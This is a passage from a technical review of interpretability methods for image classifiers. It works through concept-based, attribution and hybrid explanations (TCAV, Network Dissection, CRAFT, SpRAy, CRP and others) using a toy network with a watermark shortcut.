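For channel B of the small network, the gradient at the patch (2, 1) is (1, −1), so the search brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. If pixel values range from 0 to 3, it stops at (3, 0), a bright pixel beside a black one. A search that starts from (0, 3) never moves, because the ReLU has switched the channel off and the gradient is zero.

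Without the upper limit of 3, the first pixel would keep getting brighter. Searches in large networks need further restrictions to produce pictures that people can read. *Learned Features*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretability, lists penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels and the use of a second network that has learned what natural images look like. It also notes that the search is related to making adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, since both maximise activations.

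The alternative is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and keep those with the highest responses. These are real images, but they also contain whatever tends to accompany the pattern. The top photographs for channel B would probably be watermarked horses, and a viewer might conclude that the channel detects horses. The synthetic patch (3, 0) has no horse in it, but nobody would recognise it as a watermark without seeing the photographs. Some of the combined methods rank photographs by how much the channel contributed to the class score.

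### Naming channels automatically

Someone still has to look at these pictures and name what they have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step with a collection of images called Broden, in which labels mark objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They run the network on the whole collection and find, for each channel, the threshold that its response exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. They then enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image, mark the places above the threshold and measure how well these match the labelled region for each concept:

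IoU = (area in both the channel's region and the concept's region) / (area in either)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area of the intersection divided by the area of the union, with both areas summed over many images. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio is above 0.04, and it is named after the concept it matches best.

Suppose someone has labelled the left patch of the small network's image "watermark", and we count any positive response as strong. Channel B is active only in that patch, so its region and the label cover the same two pixels and the ratio is 1. Channel A is active in both patches, so the label covers only two of the four pixels in its region and the ratio is 0.5.

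In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, human raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names, compared with 91 per cent of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Both comparisons include only channels for which raters had already agreed with a human description. The method can find only concepts that are in Broden, so if Broden has no label for watermarks, channel B will get some other name or none.

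Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are the right units to name. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of a layer, so that each new channel was a mixture of the original ones. This loses no information, because a matching change to the next layer restores the same output. The number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80 per cent. The original channels therefore correspond to nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures do, although some other set of mixtures might do better.

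A channel's name becomes more useful to an assessor once someone shows that the network relies on that channel. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One channel had become an aeroplane detector, although aeroplanes were not among the training labels. Its overlap with labelled aeroplanes was only 9 per cent, but a threshold on its response separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

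They then switched off the channels that mattered most for "ski resort". The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Without the top 20 of the layer's 512 channels, it fell to 53.5 per cent, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed. When the researchers kept only those 20, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7 per cent. This is strong evidence that the network depends on these channels, but it doesn't establish that "snow" covers everything the snow channel responds to.

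### Testing for a chosen concept

A single channel may be too narrow a unit to represent a concept. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, used two existing methods to pair a CNN's channels with concepts, and found that the best channel for a concept varied from image to image. One can instead represent a concept as a direction, a fixed mixture of changes to all the values in a layer. Kim and colleagues call such a direction a concept activation vector, and their method testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

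An analyst who wants to know whether "striped" matters to "zebra" collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the values in one layer and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. For each zebra image x, the analyst then calculates how fast the class score would change if the layer's values moved in that direction. This is the directional derivative:

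S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of values in the layer, h is the part of the network that turns them into the class score, and ∇h is the gradient of h. The TCAV score is the share of class images for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

Any two sets of images produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, some directions for "dotted" had high scores for zebras but failed this test.

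In the small network, one can apply the test to the two channel totals, which are A = 6 and B = 1 for the example image. The class score is A + 2B, so its gradient is (1, 2). Suppose the watermarked and plain photographs differ only in channel B. The concept activation vector is then (0, 1), and S(x) = 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. This calculation does not depend on the image, so the derivative is 2 for every picture of a horse and the TCAV score is 1. This includes pictures like (0, 3, 0, 3), in which channel B is inactive and there is no watermark.

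The direction of channel A, (1, 0), has a derivative of 1 on every image, so its TCAV score is also 1. Channel B has twice the weight but the same score, because the score depends only on the signs of the derivatives. If B's weight in the class score were 0.01 instead of 2, its TCAV score would still be 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for size.

The same thing happens in any network where only a linear step separates the layer from the class score. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write this step as F(x) = w · f(x) + b, where w holds the weights for the class. The derivative in direction v is w · v, which is the same for every image, so the TCAV score for v must be 0 or 1. Averaging a channel over the image is also linear, so the same holds for the last convolutional layer of a CNN if only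 averaging and a weighted sum follow it. Random directions should give 0 about as often as 1, so 0.5 is a sensible benchmark for their average score.

TCAV scores between 0 and 1 come from earlier layers, because the ReLUs after those layers make the derivative vary between images. For example, we can apply the test to the small network's pixels. Brightening pixel 2 lowers the class score if pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2 and raises it if pixel 1 is darker. If pixel 1 were brighter in 70 out of 100 horse pictures, the TCAV score for brightening pixel 2 would be 0.3.

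Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two of Google's Inception networks. They found that stripes mattered to "zebra" and red to "fire engine", as one would hope, but the concept "female" also mattered to "apron". With only thirty search-engine pictures per concept, they found that "dumbbell" depended on arms. They also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, a kind of aneurysm typical of grade 2 scored fairly high, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight. A heat map of one retina would not have shown her that the fault affected grade 1 as a whole.

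The 2017 paper on TCAV compared it with heat maps in a case where the researchers knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong, then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. Fifty online workers who looked at heat maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Yeh and colleagues write that people who saw TCAV scores almost always got it right, but the 2017 paper describes testing people only with heat maps. The comparison also favours TCAV because the researchers already knew that captions were worth testing.

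### Discovering concepts nobody asked about

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. Their method, ACE, takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three sizes, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes every segment, runs it through the network and groups the segments that produce similar activations in a late layer. After discarding outliers, it treats each group as a concept and computes a TCAV score for it. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) notes that the centre of each group can serve as a concept activation vector.

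On Inception-V3, a later version of the network, ACE identified the players' jerseys, rather than the ball, as the most important concept for "basketball". The researchers looked through 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. An assessor could use this to make and test a general prediction, that the network may fail on images of a ball without players.

When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from images that the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80 per cent of them. People shown six segments picked out the one from a different concept 99 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for concepts that humans had labelled. But concepts that are easy to recognise can still be hard to name. When participants had to describe a concept in one word, only a little over half chose the most common word or a synonym.

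Each segment in ACE belongs to only one concept, although a patch of an image may contain several. CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation instead, which lets concepts combine. Fel and colleagues take many crops from the images that the network assigned to a class, including those it assigned wrongly. For a watermark problem this matters, because the misclassified lorries go into the analysis too. They put the layer's values into a table A, with one row per crop and one column per channel, and look for two smaller tables whose product is as close to A as possible:

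minimise ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a concept, written as a mixture of channels, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Since U and W have no negative entries, every crop is represented by adding concepts, never by subtracting them.

The factorisation is generally not unique. Suppose three crops have values (3, 1), (6, 2) and (3, 0) in the small network's two channels. The concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce these values exactly, but so do (1, 0) and (3, 1), which include "coat with watermark" but no separate watermark concept. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their values again at an earlier layer. In a test with people, about three quarters of answers matched a crop to the resulting sub-concept rather than the broader one.

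CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with one that registers size. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records how much the class score Y varies. The total Sobol index of concept i is the share of this variance that would remain, on average, if all the other multipliers were fixed:

Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

For the small network's example image, with the two channels as concepts, Y = 6M_A + 2M_B. The Sobol indices are 36/40 = 0.9 for the coat and 4/40 = 0.1 for the watermark, whereas TCAV gives both a score of 1. Variance grows with the square of the contribution, so contributions of 6 and 2 points give indices in a ratio of 9 to 1. An assessor who read the indices as shares of the class score would underestimate the watermark. Fel and colleagues tested the ranking on more than 100,000 images and found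 that removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores.

Later methods change the constraints on the factorisation. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a penalty when the reconstructed values would change the network's predictions, because a small error in the values can have a large effect on the output. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, address the lack of names for concepts. They found that with the older methods, the same concept might highlight a guitar's body in one picture and its fretboard in another. They have a language model propose names for each class, such as "maple neck" for an electric guitar, and use CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to locate the named concepts. They then keep these locations fixed and fit only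 the channel mixtures.

On 500 ImageNet classes, the named concepts did slightly better than FACE's unnamed ones at restoring predictions when added (0.973 against 0.952) and slightly worse at destroying them when removed (0.902 against 0.939). Naming the concepts therefore made little difference on these measures. But it brings back a limitation of TCAV, since the method can report a watermark only if the language model generates that concept.

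### Sparse dictionaries

CRAFT describes a layer with fewer concepts than the layer has channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that usually learns a dictionary of many more directions than there are channels. The idea is that a polysemantic channel may be part of several directions that each have one meaning. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats the entries of such a dictionary as units that can be explained in the same way as channels.

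The autoencoder takes the layer's values a, computes a strength z for each entry, and tries to rebuild a from them:

z = ReLU(Ea + b), with a ≈ Dz

Training chooses E, b and D to minimise ‖a − Dz‖² + λ Σ zⱼ. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of D are the directions. Researchers commonly fix their length at 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

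Suppose a layer has two channels, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). An image with values (3, 3) can be represented by the first two entries at strength 3 each, for a total of 6, or by the diagonal alone at a strength of about 4.2. The penalty favours the diagonal because its total is lower. If the two channels often rise together because of one thing in the images, that thing gets its own entry. People still have to find out what each entry means, for instance by looking at the photographs that activate it most.

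### Tracing circuits through the weights

The methods so far identify what a network has learned to detect and how much it matters, but not how the network computes it. For that, as Olah notes in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, one also has to understand the weights that connect the channels. For the small network, this leads to a complete rule. Each patch with pixels p and q adds the following to the class score:

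p + q + 2 × max(0, p − q)

This holds for every possible image. An assessor could use it to prove things that no number of heat maps could establish, for example that channel B never lowers the score.

Researchers have described only parts of what large networks have learned. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 detects curves and rebuilt the algorithm as an artificial network. *Curve Detectors* reports such detectors in every vision model its authors had explored in detail. *Zoom In* proposes more broadly that similar features and circuits appear across different models. If so, an assessor could reuse some of the work from one product to the next. But curves are among the simpler things a network detects, and *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether networks consist of meaningful features.

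### What a global description leaves out

A list of concepts can be correct and still omit the one that matters. Yeh and colleagues point out that TCAV shows whether a concept is related to a prediction, but not whether the concepts found so far account for it. They describe a completeness score, which compares the network's accuracy with the best accuracy that one can achieve from the concepts alone:

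completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

Their example is a model that determines whether an odd number of switches are on. Someone who knows the position of every switch but one can only guess the answer, so a list that omits one switch has a completeness of 0. A high completeness score can also be misleading. A channel that changes the classification of one image in a thousand can change accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a list without it would look almost complete.

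Even a complete list does not explain a particular decision. The watermark added 2 points to the score of (2, 1, 0, 3) and nothing to the score of (0, 3, 0, 3), although the same rule and the same TCAV scores apply to both. Kuroki and Yamasaki note that TCAV does not identify where a concept appears in an image, and methods like Network Dissection can locate a concept but do not measure its contribution to the prediction. A person contesting the first decision could learn from a global description that the network gives weight to watermarks, but not that a watermark affected their own case.

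## The case for combining the two

Supporters of hybrid explanations argue that anyone judging a prediction needs, for the same image, both an attribution map and a description of what the network has learned. A hybrid explanation explains one prediction using concepts that people have identified across many images. Some papers call hybrid methods "glocal".

For the small network's image (2, 1, 0, 3), whose map is (6, −1, 0, 3), such an explanation would show how many of pixel 1's 6 points came from the coat and how many from the watermark.

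Achtibat and colleagues give an example from a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. For three people of different ages, the attribution maps all highlight the eyes, but the channels behind the maps differ. The network placed one person between 3 and 7 because of large irises and round eyes, another between 25 and 32 because more of the white of the eye was visible, and the third over 60 because of wrinkles and heavy tear sacs. A viewer with only the maps would have to guess these reasons. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) warns that such guesses are open to confirmation bias and that people may draw contradictory conclusions from attribution maps.

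Researchers have combined local and global explanations in three ways. They group the maps of many images to find recurring patterns, look for a chosen concept within one prediction, or split one map into a separate map for each channel.

### Grouping the maps of many images

Nobody can read thousands of heat maps carefully, so Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) sort them by computer in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), computes an LRP map for every image of a class and groups similar maps. An analyst then looks at a few images from each group to work out what strategy the network uses on them. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. Researchers now call a network's reliance on a spurious cue a Clever Hans strategy.

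*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the formula for the similarity of two maps hᵢ and hⱼ:

sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and σ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the maps become more different. We can try this on four pictures for the small network.

| Image | Watermark in the left patch | Map |
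|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 3) | yes | (6, −1, 0, 3) |
| (2, 0, 0, 3) | yes | (6, 0, 0, 3) |
| (0, 3, 0, 3) | no | (0, 3, 0, 3) |
| (0, 2, 0, 3) | no | (0, 2, 0, 3) |

With σ = 2, the two watermarked pictures have a similarity of 0.88, and so do the two plain ones. The similarity between a watermarked picture and a plain one is at most 0.01.

Spectral clustering uses these similarities to find the number of groups. The standard form builds a matrix with each image's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and the negated pairwise similarities everywhere else. The number of eigenvalues close to zero is the number of groups with almost no links between them. For the four pictures, the eigenvalues are about 0, 0.02, 1.8 and 1.8. The jump after the second indicates two groups, and the analyst would find a watermark in every picture of one group and none in the other.

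Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and found four classification strategies. One group of maps highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two groups, one of portrait pictures and one of landscape pictures, highlighted a source tag, a small mark crediting the picture's origin. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which users of the collection had overlooked. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

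The classifier that made this mistake was a Fisher vector classifier, not a CNN. This older type of model summarises an image through statistics of its small patches. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which recreates the analysis with publicly documented tools, also describes it as a Fisher vector classifier. The researchers had also trained a neural network on the same photographs, and its accuracy was excellent too. Its map highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its output. The case is therefore good evidence that SpRAy can find a watermark problem, but not that CNNs trained on these pictures had one.

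The neural network had a different fault. It accepted only square images, so the software filled in the borders of other pictures. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it with SpRAy because the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had large gaps, and changing the type of padding then strongly affected the network's output. This is a better argument for grouping maps than the horse case, because the analysis found a fault that careful reading of individual maps had missed.

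SpRAy compares maps pixel by pixel, so it works best when a cue stays in the same place. If the watermark moves to the right-hand patch, as in (0, 3, 2, 1), the small network's map becomes (0, 3, 6, −1). Its similarity to (6, −1, 0, 3) is practically zero, although the network used the same watermark channel in both pictures. This may be why the source tag produced two groups, one for each picture format. If a mark appeared in random places, its maps might not form a group.

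The cue must also be common enough to form a visible group. In the reproducibility study's test on handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red, and the analysis clearly separated zeros that the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. A cue in one picture out of a thousand would be much harder to see. Separate groups do not always indicate a fault, since a network may reasonably recognise some ships by their sails and others by their wheelhouse. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) ranks classes by how cleanly their groups separate, which makes large collections more practical to search because an analyst can start with the most suspicious classes. The analyst must still look at the pictures to decide whether the groups reveal a fault.

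*Towards Linking Local and Global Explanations for AI Assessments* (Haedecke, Akila and von Rueden, 2024) describes a related method designed for people who assess AI systems, and mentions the EU AI Act as one reason for it. The method forms concept explanation clusters by grouping cases with similar input data and similar features that mattered most in their local explanations. *Global Properties from Local Explanations with Concept Explanation Clusters* (Haedecke, Akila and von Rüden, 2026) reports that the method finds rare decision patterns as well as frequent ones. Finding the rare ones would be valuable to an assessor because they have little effect on average accuracy. Haedecke's thesis on AI assessments, *Linking Local and Global Explanations for a Human-Centered Model Understanding*, also uses the clusters to study outliers and misclassified cases.

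However, the 2026 paper demonstrates the method on tables and text. A table column such as "income" means the same thing in every row, but the pixel in a given position may show part of a hoof in one photograph and sky in the next. To use the clusters on images, one would first have to express each local explanation in features that mean the same thing in every image.

### Locating a chosen concept in one prediction

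Concept activation vectors provide features that mean roughly the same in every photograph, such as "striped". But TCAV uses these vectors only for whole classes and ignores the size of each effect.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, found this problem in a network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each bar was red or green, independently of its orientation. The network classified every test image correctly without relying on colour, yet TCAV rated colour as significant in two of its three layers. The layers still encoded colour, although its derivatives were smaller than those for orientation.

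Their solution applies Integrated Gradients to a layer's values instead of to pixels. Let a be the layer's values for the image, a′ the values for a baseline, v the concept activation vector with length 1, and h the rest of the network. The integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is:

ICS = (a − a′) · v × ∫₀¹ ∇h( a′ + t(a − a′) ) · v dt

The first factor is how much of the concept the image contains compared with the baseline. The integral is the concept's average effect on the output along the path from the baseline to the image. With the small network's channel totals a = (6, 1) and a baseline of zero, the watermark direction (0, 1) gets 1 × 2 = 2 and the coat direction (1, 0) gets 6 × 1 = 6. For (0, 3, 0, 3), where channel B is inactive, the watermark gets 0. A person contesting a decision could therefore learn whether the watermark mattered in their own case, and an assessor could average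 the values over a class.

The values add up to the class score here only because the two concepts match the two channels exactly. If the example photographs of watermarks also showed more coat than the random ones, so that the concept activation vector was (0.6, 0.8), the ICS for "watermark" would be 4.4 × 2.2 = 9.68, more than the entire score of 8. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that ICS does not satisfy completeness and has no guaranteed upper limit, although values above 1 were rare in their experiments, where the output was a probability.

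As with pixels, the result depends on the baseline. Schrouff and colleagues propose several options, including subtracting a certain amount of the concept from the image's own values, a′ = a − λv. ICS then reduces to h(a) − h(a′), the drop in the output when that much of the concept is removed. This is occlusion for concepts, and it's probably the easiest version to explain to someone outside the field. It still produces only a number, and Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) point out in *Less is More* that the method cannot show the concept on the image.

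In *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) present global-to-local Concept Attribution, a method that produces a map for each concept. It is meant for systems such as automated driving, and they tested it on object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. The method runs LRP backwards from a detection to a chosen layer, keeps only the part of the relevance that lies in the direction of the concept, and continues down to the pixels. LRP's conservation rule no longer holds, because the method deliberately discards the rest of the relevance.

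One test examined why a detector had labelled something as a person. The maps gave positive values to a surfboard, a pair of skis and a stop sign, all of which often appear near people in the training pictures. A developer of a driving system would want to know whether the detector is less reliable for pedestrians who are not next to a stop sign. The test does not answer this question, because it consists of individual examples and does not measure how often the detector misses such pedestrians.

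Motzkus and colleagues also found weaknesses in the concept vectors. The maps varied considerably with the method used to compute the vector and, for two of the methods, with the layer. When they sorted pictures by how much the detector used the concept "wheel", pictures with similar results showed wheels of similar size and orientation, on similar vehicles. The vector apparently represented some particular views of wheels instead of wheels in general. A blank map for "wheel" could therefore mean either that the detector did not use the wheel or that the vector does not cover wheels seen from that angle.

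Visual-TCAV provides both a map and a number. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, average the concept activation vector over all positions, which leaves one weight pᵢ for each channel Fᵢ. The map of where the network recognises the concept is:

M = ReLU( Σᵢ pᵢ × Fᵢ )

The method measures how much the concept contributed to a class by applying Integrated Gradients to the layer, keeping the positive values, and counting them only in channels that match the concept and at positions where the map is active. With weights of 0 for channel A and 1 for channel B, the small network's map is (1, 0), which places the watermark in the left patch. Channel B contributed 2 of the 8 points in that patch, so the watermark's attribution is 0.25 if the map is at full strength there. Because the method discards negative values, it cannot show that a concept counted against a class.

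In one example, a CNN mistook an ox for a dalmatian. The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score, a kind of explanation that a heat map of the ox could not provide.

De Santis and colleagues also tested the method in a case where they could check the answer. They trained five networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. The share of images with a letter tag ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the networks. They then tested the networks on pictures with the wrong tags. The more a network relied on the tags, the more its accuracy fell. The attributions largely followed these changes. TCAV scores for the networks trained with tags stayed high for both the tags and the objects.

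The network trained only on tagged pictures had learned to answer "zebra" whenever it saw neither of the other two tags. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the zebra tag an attribution of almost zero. But someone who tested only that tag would not have discovered that the network was relying on the absence of the other two.

These methods need examples of every concept. De Santis and colleagues used 30 pictures for each concept whose images they collected through search engines. On a computer with a consumer graphics card, explaining a prediction across seven layers took one to two minutes, and a class-level result from 200 images took 5 to 30 minutes. Choosing the concepts is the greater difficulty, since the method cannot verify that the list is complete.

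*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a separate network marks them in the images. The method keeps concepts that appear in at least 15 per cent of a class's pictures and whose marked areas cover enough of the object. For ImageNet this produced 3,602 concepts. The method then computes a concept activation vector from cut-out segments, to avoid mixing in the background. It multiplies the map of where the concept appears by the LRP relevance of the matching channels. To combine the concepts into one map, it weights each by how far the class probability falls when the concept's region is blanked out.

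On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, this map did slightly better than eight conventional methods in tests that add or remove pixels in order of importance. It scored 59.11 for adding pixels (higher is better), against 58.03 for the next best method, and 8.49 for removing them (lower is better), against 9.53. The method can produce these maps only for CNNs, but it can also analyse class-level concepts in vision transformers.

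Elisha and colleagues suggest that basing explanations on recognisable concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations. This could be a disadvantage for an assessor, because a watermark could be missing from the explanation while still affecting the network's decisions. As with the named concepts of Akash and colleagues, a watermark can appear in the explanation only if the language model proposes it, and a mark in the corner covers no part of the horse. Elisha and colleagues also warn that biases in the language model could carry over into the explanations.

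### Splitting one map by channel

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), developed by Achtibat and colleagues, does not require anyone to choose concepts in advance. It runs LRP backwards as usual, but at a chosen layer it lets relevance through only for selected channels. If zᵢⱼ is what input i contributed to unit j, zⱼ is the sum of these contributions, and θ is the set of selected channels, then input i receives:

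Rᵢ←ⱼ(x | θ) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × δⱼ × Rⱼ(x | θ)

The mask δⱼ is 1 if unit j belongs to a selected channel and 0 if it does not. With every channel selected, this is ordinary LRP. With one channel selected, the result is a map of that channel's contribution to this prediction. For the small network, this gives two maps:

| Selected channel | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
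| A, "coat texture" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B, "watermark" | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 6 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The watermark channel contributed 4 of the 6 points that the ordinary map gave to pixel 1, but only 2 points across the whole image, because it contributed −2 at pixel 2. A clinician who asked about the bright spot would therefore correctly be told that it came mostly from the watermark, even though the decision as a whole came mostly from the coat.

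The maps for all the channels in a layer add up to the full map, because each one keeps a separate part of the same relevance. Adding up a channel's values within a region shows how much that channel contributed there. In the left patch, the coat channel contributed 3 points and the watermark channel 2. Selecting channels in two layers at once shows how a network builds one concept from others. In a VGG-16 that recognised a bird called a bee-eater, a channel for "animal on branch" used earlier channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

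Switching off channel B in the small network would lower the score by exactly the watermark's 2 points, because only a weighted sum follows. Larger networks have further ReLUs after most layers, so the effect of switching off a channel can differ from what its relevance suggests and must be measured separately.

Someone still has to find out what each channel responds to. Instead of choosing the photographs with the strongest response, Achtibat and colleagues use Relevance Maximisation, which ranks photographs by how much the channel contributed to a particular class score:

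T(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ)

Here the sum runs over the channel's positions. In the small network, the two rankings are the same, because channel B's relevance is always twice its response. In a deeper network they can differ considerably. In one VGG-16, several channels responded to buttons on both laptops and remote controls. The channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts counted in favour of "laptop" and against "remote control". These channels would have looked almost interchangeable in photographs chosen by response alone.

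### The watermark on the safe

Achtibat and colleagues used both techniques to examine how a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet classified a photograph of a safe. The attribution map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, where there was a watermark. This part of the analysis was an ordinary local explanation.

They then ranked the channels in a later convolutional layer by their relevance within that band. The top six were filters 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486. Photographs chosen by activation suggested that these filters detected white strokes. Relevance Maximisation indicated more specifically that the network used them to detect white strokes in written characters.

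To measure how much the prediction depended on the watermark, the researchers set the 20 most relevant of these filters to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its top four classes. They concluded that the filters helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive. The network evidently also used other features of the picture. Achtibat and colleagues take this to confirm that it works correctly on safes without watermarks, but a test on one photograph is not enough to support that. They also mention another example where a network depended strongly on a spurious cue.

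The researchers then extended the analysis from one image to the whole network by searching for other classes in which filter 361 was highly relevant. They found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The lettering was thin, white and sometimes hard to see, which may be why nobody had removed these pictures from the collection. CRP maps for filter 361 confirmed that its relevance came from the characters, so the network had learned to use one spurious cue for several classes.

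Repairing the network by deleting filter 361 could make it worse at other classes. The same search showed that the network also used the filter to recognise a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, where thin white lines are valid evidence. Achtibat and colleagues recommend a correction that applies only to the affected classes. A developer with only the map of the safe, or only a description of filter 361 as a detector of white strokes, would not have had enough information to choose that repair.

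All this takes little computation. A map for one channel takes about as long as a backward pass through the network, and an overview of the channels that dominate each part of an image takes seconds. The number of maps to read is a bigger problem. Kondapaneni and colleagues calculate that CRP can produce about 8,000 maps for a single image in ResNet-34, a mid-sized CNN. Achtibat and colleagues deal with this by showing only the most relevant channels, which leaves out any channel that matters slightly in very many images.

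Kondapaneni and colleagues instead use non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT applies to a layer's values, to compress the maps into ten. For five bird species, they compared these maps with the features that expert guides use to tell the birds apart, and they report only a slight loss of quality. This comparison measures agreement with experts, so a map would not score higher for revealing a watermark.

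CRP also inherits LRP's assumptions, including the choice of rules for each layer, and adds the assumption that each channel stands for one concept. Achtibat and colleagues accept that networks generally spread concepts over sets of channels. A user can select such a set instead of a single channel, but somebody has to decide which channels belong together. Achtibat and colleagues also describe their own names for the channels as subjective. In their experiment with online participants, the explanations helped people to spot a planted artefact, but those participants knew what to look for. For a polysemantic channel, the numbers on the map could be entirely correct even if the channel's name covered only one of the things it detects.

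## Two rival answers: build interpretable networks, or rely on testing

Attribution maps, concept methods and their hybrids all explain an already trained network. Some critics would replace that network with an interpretable one, at least where a mistake could do serious harm. Others would keep it and judge it by its test results, much as doctors prescribe drugs that have passed trials without fully knowing how they work.

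### The argument for replacement

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, and could cause catastrophic harm. If such an explanation were right about every input, it could replace the network.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. It argues that high-stakes decisions probably never require an opaque model, and that most people never try to build an interpretable one. On this view, developers should have to show that an interpretable model performed worse before they use an opaque network.

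### Prototypes and concept bottlenecks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), which compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Its convolutional layers turn an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of channel values at each position. The network also stores prototypes, which are lists of the same length, and training moves each one onto the nearest patch of a training picture from its class. For a new picture, the network finds the smallest squared distance d² between each prototype and any position in the grid, and converts it into a similarity:

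s = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and wing bars look like those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures.

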